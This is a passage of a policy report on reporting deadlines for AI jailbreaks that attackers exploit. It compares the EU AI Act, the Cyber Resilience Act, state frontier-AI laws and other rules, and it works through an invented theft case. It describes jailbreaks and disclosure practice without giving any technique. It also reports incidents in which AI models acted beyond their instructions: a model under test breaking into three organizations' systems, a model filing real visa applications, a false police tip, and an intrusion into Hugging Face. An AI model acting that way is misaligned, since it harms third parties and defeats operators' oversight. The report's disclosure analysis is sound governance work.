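# Reporting deadlines for AI model vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting

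## What is reported, to whom, and when the clock starts

A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that makes an AI model give help that its safeguards should refuse. Researchers and people who mean harm keep finding jailbreaks, even in the most advanced models. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, and note that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks.

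Once a developer learns that attackers are using a jailbreak against its model, it has to decide whom to tell and by when. A government agency might warn the targets or open an investigation. Other developers might find the same weakness in their own models. The people under attack need to know soonest. The public has some claim to know eventually, but telling the public also tells attackers who have not yet heard of the jailbreak. Early reports also tend to be less accurate, since a developer that reports on the first day may not yet know what happened. A reporting deadline settles these trade-offs by fixing a recipient, a number of hours and a trigger, the event that starts the clock. Most of the vocabulary comes from software security, which has decades of practice with disclosure, and some of it fits AI models badly.

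### Exploited flaws and demonstrated flaws

A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request, while a narrow one unlocks a single task or a few. Attackers can also use stolen accounts or access bought from a reseller. "Misuse channel" is the general name for any route by which people turn a model to harmful use. The wider term is useful because definitions from security can miss part of the problem. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI security incident as an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to harm, such as injury or the disruption of critical infrastructure. That definition may not cover a case where a criminal buys resold access and asks only for things the model would give anyone, because the system still works as designed, however much damage follows.

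A flaw counts as actively exploited when reliable evidence shows that a malicious actor is using it against real targets. The US version of this test appears in *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a guide to the catalog of exploited software flaws kept by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agency distinguishes "exploitable", meaning how easily an attacker could use a flaw, from "exploited", meaning that someone has tried. Failed attacks count as exploitation, including attacks on a honeypot, a decoy machine that defenders set up to attract intruders, but scanning, security research and proof-of-concept code do not.

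European law has a similar but seemingly narrower test. *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a guide from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, calls for reliable evidence that a malicious actor is exploiting the flaw in the wild. Recital 68 of the Act, quoted on the explanatory page *Actively exploited vulnerability*, refers to a manufacturer establishing that a security breach affecting users or other people "has resulted" from the flaw. That wording seems to exclude failed attacks, which CISA's test would count. The difference is large for AI models because people try published jailbreaks on new models all the time. A rule that counted every refused attempt by someone with bad intentions would make almost any well-known jailbreak "actively exploited" on the day of a model's release.

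CISA's wording also assumes that the attacker runs malicious code on a machine without the owner's permission. Someone who jailbreaks a model is often a paying customer typing text into a service any customer can use, and the harm is to a third party whose systems the developer cannot see. Reliable evidence of active exploitation therefore has to show both that the jailbreak worked on the model and that a malicious actor used the result against a real target. A developer may be able to confirm the first from its own logs but not the second.

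The best-known jailbreak of 2026 shows that a flaw can have serious consequences even when only researchers have demonstrated it. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, and within days US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it. The Commerce Department responded with an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic cut off public access entirely. Anthropic and the administration disagreed about the jailbreak's severity. Anthropic described a potential narrow jailbreak supported only by verbal evidence, while the administration cited a highly credible partner. In this account, researchers broke the safeguards, so the jailbreak was a proof of concept under CISA's test, and a deadline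 triggered by active exploitation would not have applied.

Current ways of grading jailbreaks measure severity separately from exploitation. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic published a draft scale that runs from 0 to 4 and adds up scores for four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. CNAS proposes four axes that measure similar things. Neither proposal includes a score for whether attackers are already using the jailbreak. A lawmaker who wants a reporting threshold, a level of harm or risk below which no report is due, has to base it on severity, exploitation, or a combination of the two.

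### Three acts that share the name "reporting"

"Reporting" can mean a researcher telling a developer, a developer telling an authority or another developer in confidence, or anyone telling the public.

In software, researchers who report a flaw to a developer customarily follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes this as going public only after telling the vendor and giving it enough time to deal with the problem. That time is called the disclosure window. The recitals to the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act call for manufacturers to set up a similar process, so that they can diagnose and remedy a flaw before the details reach third parties or the public. The practice is still rare for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete route for reporting them,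 mostly under non-disclosure agreements that can silence the researcher indefinitely. Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no such agreement.

Reporting deadlines for exploited vulnerabilities apply mainly to the developer's confidential report, which goes to an authority or another developer and stays unpublished. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes two kinds of confidential reporting. Information sharing is a continuous exchange among developers, researchers and governments, while incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated government body. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an existing agreement for sharing among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Under it, members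 exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities relevant to national security and public safety. Such sharing has no natural deadline because it is ongoing, but several laws now set deadlines for formal notification.

Public disclosure reveals a vulnerability's existence or details to everyone, including attackers. CISA notes that publishing proof-of-concept code can make exploitation more likely, though this does not mean that anyone will use it. Anthropic's draft scale also accounts for the risk from publication. It gives a jailbreak zero for ease of discovery if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and the full score if it is already public, so publication alone can raise its severity band.

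Victims do not fit neatly into any of these acts. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) has separate practices for coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and informing the public. It is voluntary guidance from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency (CISA). The separation makes sense for jailbreaks too, because each recipient needs different information. A hospital needs to know that someone has attacked it and which systems to check, but it doesn't need the text of the jailbreak. A rival developer needs the technical details and may not need the hospital's name.

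### Six dates and a 72-hour deadline

The history of an exploited jailbreak includes at least six dates: the first exploitation, the developer's detection of it, the confirmation that it is real, the report, the fix and the publication. The detection lag is the time from first exploitation to detection, and the reporting lag is the time from detection until the developer tells someone outside the company. A 72-hour deadline means little unless the rule states which date starts the clock.

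In a hypothetical case, attackers first use a jailbreak on 1 March. The developer notices suspicious activity on 20 March, confirms on 24 March that attackers are behind it, and concludes on 29 March that the consequences are serious.

| Event that starts the clock | Date of the event | 72 hours end on | Days since first exploitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First exploitation | 1 March | 4 March | 3 |
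| Detection | 20 March | 23 March | 22 |
| Confirmation | 24 March | 27 March | 26 |
| Finding that the incident is serious | 29 March | 1 April | 31 |

If the clock starts at first exploitation, the deadline passes sixteen days before the developer knows about the exploitation, so nobody could comply except by luck. The other starting points are all workable, and the latest allows nine more days than the earliest. The longest delay that a rule permits is the detection lag, plus the time from detection to the trigger, plus the deadline itself. With confirmation as the trigger, that is 19 + 4 + 3 = 26 days. Cutting the deadline from 72 hours to 24 would shorten the delay by two days, while halving the detection lag would shorten it by nine and a half.

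The choice of trigger also affects developers' incentives. If the clock starts at confirmation, a developer can postpone its duty to report by investigating slowly. Starting the clock at detection requires the developer to file before it knows much, so some reports will turn out to be false alarms. The usual compromise is staged reporting, with separate deadlines for a short early warning that something is being exploited, a fuller notification, and a final report.

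Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the clock starts when the manufacturer becomes "aware". The law firm Jones Day (2026) explains that, under the official guidance, a manufacturer is aware once an initial assessment has given it a reasonable degree of certainty that someone is exploiting the flaw. That point falls between detection and full confirmation, and only the manufacturer can say where. According to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, the EU's reporting platform opened in September 2026 without a working field for when a manufacturer became aware of active exploitation, so manufacturers have to prove the time from their own records.

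Detection is no better defined. Anthropic has said that it learns of jailbreaks through classifiers that scan traffic after the fact, a bounty program for outside researchers, and contractors who watch public forums and black markets. It is unclear whether the clock should start when a notice such as an automated flag, an email or a forum post arrives, or when a person reads it. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, the developer formerly known as xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. That jailbreak was a demonstration, but if the email had reported real attacks, the company could have argued that it was unaware of them even though the facts were in its inbox.

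"First exploitation" is also ambiguous because, as Bieringer and colleagues point out, one vulnerability may cause several incidents and several vulnerabilities may combine in one incident. If attackers use the same jailbreak on ten victims over two months, a rule based on vulnerabilities requires one report, while a rule based on incidents requires up to ten, each with its own deadline.

Almost all of a reporting delay can occur before the developer detects the incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months. Most of that time passed before detection, so with a 72-hour deadline running from detection, the police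 would have heard only days earlier, perhaps a week or so.

### How model flaws differ from software flaws

When a software company fixes a flaw, its customers usually have to install the fix, and a public warning gives them a reason to hurry. CISA adds a flaw to its catalog only when there is a clear action to take, such as applying the vendor's update. A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, so a change to its safeguards reaches every customer without their installing anything. Anthropic changed Fable 5 this way. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported on 1 July that the model had returned with a new classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests and answers. One of the main arguments for publishing software flaws early is therefore much weaker for hosted models, and the case for prompt reporting has to rest on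 the other people who can act: victims, investigators and rival developers.

Central control makes a report harder for its recipient to check. Cattell and colleagues observe that users of a hosted model cannot see which version they are using, and that nobody can reproduce a problem after it is fixed. An authority that hears of a jailbreak a month late may have only the developer's logs as evidence.

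Once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without the developer. The developer can release a safer version but cannot recall the copies already in circulation. Those copies never get the fix, so a rule that delays publication of a vulnerability until it is fixed would delay it forever. Hosted models can also take a long time to fix. Anthropic's draft scale allows a higher rating for a jailbreak that exploits a fundamental capability and will be slow to patch.

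A jailbreak may also work on models from several companies. Software vendors have the same problem with shared components, but they can look up which products contain the faulty code. With jailbreaks, somebody has to try the technique on each model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also find it unclear whether a researcher who has signed a non-disclosure agreement may tell a second developer about a universal jailbreak that affects both. If not, the developer that hears first may be the only party free to warn the others.

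Finally, whether an attack on a model succeeds is a matter of probability. Cattell and colleagues argue that machine-learning models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. One bad answer may be ordinary error, although a few kinds of answer are unacceptable even once. Confirming an exploit therefore takes longer than in software, where an exploit usually works or does not. It is also harder to say when the vulnerability was fixed. According to Poireault, the new Fable 5 classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent of the rest, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Real attempts are not independent, and a developer may well ban the account long before the hundredth. Still, fixing a model means lowering the attack's success rate,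 and someone has to decide how low the rate must be before an embargo can end.

A jailbreak's severity can also change over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell just before then would have rated as severe, but it would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A reporting threshold tied to severity would need regular revision to account for what attackers can already do without the model.

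### Jailbreaks and control incidents

In October 2026 NIST, NSA and CISA defined a different kind of event, the "super intelligence control incident", where "super intelligence" is the US administration's term for advanced AI. It occurs when an AI agent, a system that can act on its own toward a goal, takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set or the operator's ability to oversee it. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action. If an attacker plants hidden instructions in material the agent reads, the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, so the attack is not primarily a control incident. The same is true of jailbreaks by criminals.

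The agencies also separate control incidents from cybersecurity incidents. In a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem, and in a cybersecurity incident a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, dated 30 July 2026, disclosed that a Claude model under test had reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Other control incidents involve no intrusion. Hoefer describes a model that Anthropic had told to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August.

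Hoefer reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force created in the fall of 2026, is looking at breaches, hacks and jailbreaks together, and has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. But the distinction between jailbreaks and control incidents matters for deadlines. If a developer reports an exploited jailbreak, the attackers may learn of the report and change their methods, or others may copy them. With a control incident there is usually no attacker to alert, so the argument for holding back is weaker. The evidence on delay from control incidents does apply to jailbreaks. It covers how long a developer took to notice that its model had done harm, and how long it then took to tell anyone.

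## Deadlines now written into law

None of the laws in this section contains the word "jailbreak", so a developer that finds criminals using a jailbreak has to work out whether the event fits a category written for something else, such as a catastrophe caused by AI, a flaw in a product or a leak of personal data. The deadlines are mostly short, but it is often hard to tell whether they apply.

### AI laws

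Four laws set reporting duties for the developers of the most capable models. Two of them take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law and status | Event that starts the clock | Recipient | Deadline | Threshold | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 55. Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | None stated in the Act. Under the Code of Practice, learning of the model's involvement | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay". Under the Code, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | "Serious incident" | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
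| California SB 53. In force since January 2026 | Discovering the incident | Office of Emergency Services. In imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Critical safety incident" | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act. From 1 January 2027 | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | New office in the Department of Financial Services. In imminent danger, as in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours in imminent danger | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, large developers only |
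| Illinois SB 315. From 1 January 2027 | Facts that support a reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and Attorney General. In imminent danger, as in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours in imminent danger | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. As reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the article requires developers of these models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules. It sets no deadline in days. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

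The specific deadlines come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can sign to show that they comply. Signatories commit to a first report within two days of learning that their model played a part in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. These deadlines apply even if they only reasonably suspect that the model contributed. They also commit to sending updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Developers that have not signed, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, still have to satisfy Article 55, but it sets no fixed number of days.

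According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a developer may group several similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest. So if attackers exploit the same jailbreak at ten companies, the developer can file one report, but must do so by the deadline for the first company's case. Fines for high-risk AI systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. Article 101 of the Act sets the same maximum for general-purpose models.

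California's law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It limits fines to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the full text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A smaller developer of a frontier model must therefore report but faces no fine under the Act for failing to. The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report later but doesn't have to, so staged reporting is voluntary.

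The 15 days run from "discovering the critical safety incident". If a developer discovers exploitation in week one but learns only in week six that the damage was large enough to qualify, then on a literal reading the 15 days start in week six. New York and Illinois partly address this by counting from when the developer has learned enough for a "reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred. But the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also allows 72 hours "from a determination", and it joins the two starting points with "or" without specifying which governs if they fall on different days. Reasonable belief will nearly always come first, so a developer that could choose the determination would gain time. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has only the reasonable-belief trigger.

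New York's amended text became law on 27 March 2026, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex (2026), and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the third state law of its kind and the first to require independent safety audits. All three states can accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of their own, but Reuters journalists Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no single federal law aimed at developers of highly capable AI and no general system for reporting dangerous AI behavior.

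Reports under the three state laws are confidential. Each law exempts them from public-records requests, and each state will publish only anonymized yearly summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. This confidentiality limits the risk of tipping off attackers. The agencies may share reports with other parts of government. Neither the state laws nor Article 55 requires the developer to warn the victim or other developers whose models may have the same weakness.

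### General cybersecurity and data laws

The other rules apply to many kinds of company and mostly predate concern about jailbreaks.

| Law and status | Event that starts the clock | Recipient | Deadline | Threshold | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14. Since 11 September 2026 | Becoming aware | National response team and ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency. Affected users | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix is available | Any actively exploited vulnerability in a "product with digital elements" | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
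| EU NIS2 Directive, Article 23. Through national laws, due by October 2024 | Becoming aware | National response team or regulator | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month after the second notice | "Significant" incident at an organization in a listed sector | Ceiling of at least €10 million or 2% of turnover, lower for less critical sectors |
| EU GDPR, Articles 33 and 34. Since May 2018 | Becoming aware | Data protection authority. The people affected, if the risk to them is high | 72 hours. To the people affected, without undue delay | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk | €10 million or 2% of turnover |
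| US SEC rule. Since December 2023 | The company's finding that the incident is material | The public | Four business days | Cybersecurity incident material to investors | No fixed sum |
| US CIRCIA. Passed in 2022, binding once CISA's final rule takes effect | Reasonable belief, or payment of a ransom | CISA | 72 hours, or 24 hours after a ransom payment | Substantial incident at a critical-infrastructure organization | Subpoena and court action, no fixed fine |
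| US state breach laws. In all 50 states | Usually discovery | Affected residents, in many states also the attorney general | Varies. 30 days in California and New York | Exposure of certain personal information | Varies |

The Cyber Resilience Act most closely fits an exploited jailbreak, because it is the only one of these laws that requires reporting because of exploitation itself, with no minimum level of harm. Under the process described on the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the manufacturer files once, on a single online platform. The notice goes to the computer security response team in the country of the manufacturer's main establishment and, barring particularly exceptional circumstances, simultaneously to ENISA. The national team then passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale, but may delay this in exceptional cases. "Severe incidents" that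 affect a product's security have the same first two deadlines, with a final report due within a month. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, but has no fixed number of hours to do so. Most of the Act's other duties begin only in December 2027, but the reporting duty already covers products sold before then.

NIS2, the GDPR, CIRCIA and the state breach laws place the duty to report on whoever runs the systems or holds the data that attackers reached. When criminals use a jailbroken model to break into another company, that duty usually falls on the victim. The model's developer may be the only party that knows what happened and yet have no duty to report under any of these laws.

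In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's reporting deadline from 72 hours to 96 and requiring reports only for breaches likely to put people at high risk. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) leaves most of its scope to a rule that CISA has to write, and its deadlines don't bind anyone until that rule takes effect. CISA proposed a version in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final rule from October 2025 to May 2026.

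The Securities and Exchange Commission's rule applies only to companies that report to it. As Merken and Scarcella explain, the four business days begin when a company determines that a cybersecurity incident is material to investors. The company therefore controls when the deadline starts, although the rule forbids unreasonable delay in deciding. The rule is also the only one here whose reports are immediately public, so attackers can read them too, and the Attorney General can therefore postpone a filing that would endanger national security or public safety.

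### One theft and ten rules

This invented case is set in the spring of 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws are in force. A developer hosts a model above every computing threshold, has revenue of several billion dollars and is listed on a US stock exchange. It has signed the Code of Practice and sells access to the model in Europe through a website, a phone app and a programming interface.

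On day 0, attackers start using a universal jailbreak. Monitoring flags suspicious traffic on day 20. On day 22, the developer's staff confirm the exploitation and learn from the logs that the attackers used the model's help to break into a parcel-delivery company with customers in Europe and the United States. The attackers took €2 million and copied customers' bank details. A new filter blocks the jailbreak on day 25. Nobody is hurt, people direct the model throughout, and the developer's own systems and data remain intact. The parcel company notices nothing until the developer phones it on day 22.

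| Rule | Report due from the developer | Report due from the parcel company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Disputed. If due, without undue delay after day 22. Under the Code, by day 27 or day 37 | None |
| California SB 53 | None | None |
| New York RAISE Act | None | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | None | None |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Disputed. If due, on days 23, 25 and 39 | None |
| NIS2 | Probably none | Days 23 and 25, then a month later, if the incident is "significant" |
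| GDPR | None | Day 25 |
| SEC rule | None, unless the company finds the incident material | Only if listed in the US and the theft is material |
| CIRCIA | None | Day 25, if CISA's rule is in effect and covers the company |
| State breach laws | None | Day 52 at the latest for residents of California and New York, if the details copied are of a kind those laws cover |

The developer has no undisputed duty to report to anyone. The parcel company has several reporting duties, but they started on day 22 only because the developer phoned, which none of the ten rules required. If the developer had said nothing and the company had noticed the missing money on day 60, its GDPR report would have been due on day 63.

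The Cyber Resilience Act dates are based on the developer becoming "aware" on day 22. A regulator could argue that the automated flag on day 20 was enough to make the developer aware. The early warning would then be due on day 21, before staff had confirmed anything. Day 22 looks like the better answer if staff started work on the flag promptly, because awareness under the official guidance requires an initial assessment. If the flag sat unread for two days, the developer's position would be weaker. The final report is due 14 days after a corrective measure is available, which gives day 39 if the filter counts as one. A filter that still let a few attempts through might not count.

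### Why the state laws miss it

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in almost the same words, with four categories:

- access to, or theft or alteration of, a model's weights without authorization, resulting in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialized
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

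The theft clearly falls outside the categories for stolen weights and loss of control. It also falls outside the deception category, which covers a model that deceives its developer, not a user who deceives the model with a jailbreak.

The remaining category is catastrophic risk, and the theft falls outside it for two reasons. First, it was too small. The definition requires a contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. A fall in the victim's share price doesn't count toward the total. Second, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight". The thieves were supervising the model closely, so on the plain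 wording the developer would have had nothing to report even if they had stolen $2 billion.

How the laws define a critical safety incident matters more for misuse than the number of hours does. Shortening the deadline from California's 15 days to 72 hours in New York and Illinois makes no difference to the theft. The 24-hour rule doesn't help much either, because it applies only to incidents that already qualify as critical safety incidents and pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a developer learns that a customer has used a jailbreak to get help planning a shooting, these laws don't require it to call the police, however urgent the danger, because the incident doesn't fit any of the four categories. Even with a chemical weapon, the catastrophic-risk category requires harm to have occurred, so a developer that caught someone halfway through building one could lawfully say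 nothing under all three laws.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, using a different case, the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's models into the AI platform Hugging Face. They note that three of the four categories require actual harm, and that the deception category requires several contested conditions to hold at once. A developer may need a full investigation to find out whether a model deceived it or whether catastrophic risk has risen. Arnold and Llerena object that this gets the order wrong, because "the purpose of incident reporting is to produce that information". In *AI Goes Off Script*, dated 30 November, Fischer and Presta (2026) found that no incident of a model breaking out of its limits had clearly met the definition.

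A narrow definition keeps a small state office from being overwhelmed by reports of failed jailbreaks, and it fits the California legislature's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But Arnold and Llerena argue that the reports are so brief that covering a much wider range of incidents would add little work for developers, and that narrow categories make more sense for more demanding disclosures. I find their argument persuasive for confirmed thefts with a known victim, which are presumably far rarer than failed attempts.

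### The reach of "serious incident" in the AI Act

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), a serious incident has to be an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" and has to cause, even if only indirectly, death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that industry has criticized it for this.

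For the parcel company, the obvious outcome is harm to property. Whether €2 million is "serious" may depend on whether it is measured against the size of the company or of the economy. Copying the bank details might also count as an infringement of fundamental rights, since EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right. Causation is easier to show because the definition includes indirect effects.

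It is less clear whether there was an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system". A developer could argue that the model worked and a criminal abused it. The European Commission's *Recital 115* page supports the opposite view, because it calls for a report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident", and "use" includes criminal use. The recital also lists the circumvention of safety measures among the matters to consider in cybersecurity protection. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties of their own.

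The Commission has also said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, though Fischer and Presta note that this guidance isn't binding. The Code of Practice sets its five-day deadline for a similar category. Neither specifies whether this covers breaches of someone else's systems with the model's help, or only breaches of the developer's own. The developer in the invented case has until day 27 if the breach of someone else's systems counts and until day 37 if only the property harm does, so a cautious signatory would file by day 27.

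The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives more detailed guidance on the related duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. It describes one aim of reporting as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. It doesn't cover general-purpose models, but the definition of a serious incident is the same for both, so its interpretation of the terms may also apply to them.

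Regulators have begun to test the definition. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion, but the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. They consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. In another case, known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) reported. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. By late November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. A ruling on the Hugging Face intrusion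 would clarify how much harm is "serious", but it might not settle how the definition applies to jailbreaks, since no criminal was directing the models in that case.

### Whether a hosted model is a "product with digital elements"

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products, and a hosted model looks more like a service. Whether the Act covers hosted models depends on its definitions, because the Commission's July 2026 guidance doesn't bind the courts. The guidance does help determine when a manufacturer becomes aware of an exploited vulnerability.

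A "product with digital elements" is a software or hardware product together with its "remote data processing solutions". These solutions are remote processing that the product needs to perform one of its functions, using software that the manufacturer designed or is responsible for. The recitals give the example of a mobile app that needs access to a programming interface or database run by the app's manufacturer. They exclude websites that don't support the functionality of a product.

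A chat app on a phone fits the example well because the developer supplies the app to customers, and it can do almost nothing without the model on the developer's servers. The model is therefore arguably part of the product, which would make an exploited weakness in it reportable. If the developer offered the same model only through a website, there would probably be no product and therefore no duty to report. Downloadable weights supplied commercially are easier to treat as software products in their own right.

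In the invented case, the developer sells access by all three routes. If the thieves used the phone app, the argument for requiring a report is fairly strong. If they used the programming interface, the developer could reply that they never used the product. A regulator could answer that the same model runs behind the app, so the product contains the weakness wherever the thieves exploited it. The regulator's argument seems to fit the Act's purpose better, since the app's users depend on the same safeguards, but it is untested.

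The developer could also dispute that a jailbreak is a "vulnerability". The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. EU law defines cyber threats to include actions that could harm people other than a system's users, which would cover harm to the parcel company. Active exploitation also requires that a malicious actor exploited the flaw "in a system without permission of the system owner". A paying customer has permission to use the model, though not to defeat its safeguards.

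If hosted models are covered, a developer would have to send an early warning within 24 hours for every jailbreak that it knows a malicious actor has exploited, including ones that did trivial damage, because Article 14 has no severity threshold. If they are not covered, the EU's fastest reporting rule would not apply to the theft.

### Rules in twenty other jurisdictions

Outside the United States and China, few governments have gone as far as the EU. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. It covers provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting as of 30 July 2026, and records confirmed gaps as well as rules. It finds no jurisdiction outside the EU that legally requires a model developer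 to have its models evaluated.

Only 22% of the identified provisions are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI. Incident reports mostly go through channels that governments built for other purposes, so the duties tend to fall on businesses those older regimes already supervised, such as platforms and companies that deploy AI, and seldom on the model's developer. This is a serious limitation for exploited jailbreaks, because a deploying company may see one strange conversation while the developer can see the same technique across thousands of accounts.

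Schwab and colleagues also draw on a comparison of SB 53 and the AI Act by Gomez and colleagues, which found gaps that recur across the twenty jurisdictions. The laws do not require reports of near misses, and they provide no way to add up related incidents that each fall below the threshold. If the thieves in the invented case had taken €20,000 from each of a hundred companies, the total would still be €2 million, but each theft would be easier to dismiss as too small to report.

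## Economic models of when to report

The legal deadlines run from 24 hours to 15 days. Economists have studied two related questions: how long a software vendor should have to fix a flaw before it becomes public, and whether companies should have to tell people about stolen data. Their models explain why companies tend to fix flaws and report thefts too slowly, but not how many hours a company should have to report an exploited jailbreak confidentially. A simple calculation with invented inputs can show what that deadline depends on.

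### How the threat of publication speeds up a fix

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a game in which a social planner, such as a public body that coordinates disclosure, sets the disclosure window and a vendor decides when to release a patch. The planner tries to minimize the total cost to everyone, while the vendor considers only its own costs. A faster patch is more expensive to develop, and the vendor bears only part of users' losses from attacks, so it typically releases the patch later than would be best for society.

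The planner can counter this by threatening to publish. Publication leads to more attacks, and a vendor without a patch bears part of the extra losses. Arora and colleagues find that the planner should shorten the window to get the vendor to patch sooner, and that the vendor will sometimes release the patch on the day of disclosure. They also find that a longer window doesn't always produce a better patch.

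Suppose, for example, that a patch costs the vendor $900,000 divided by the number of days spent making it. Until the patch is released, attacks cost $10,000 a day while the vulnerability is unpublished and $100,000 a day once it is published. The vendor bears a tenth of those losses.

| Flaw becomes public | Patch arrives | Total cost to vendor and users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only with the patch | Day 30 | $330,000 |
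| Day 20 | Day 20 | $245,000 |
| Day 10 | Day 10 | $190,000 |
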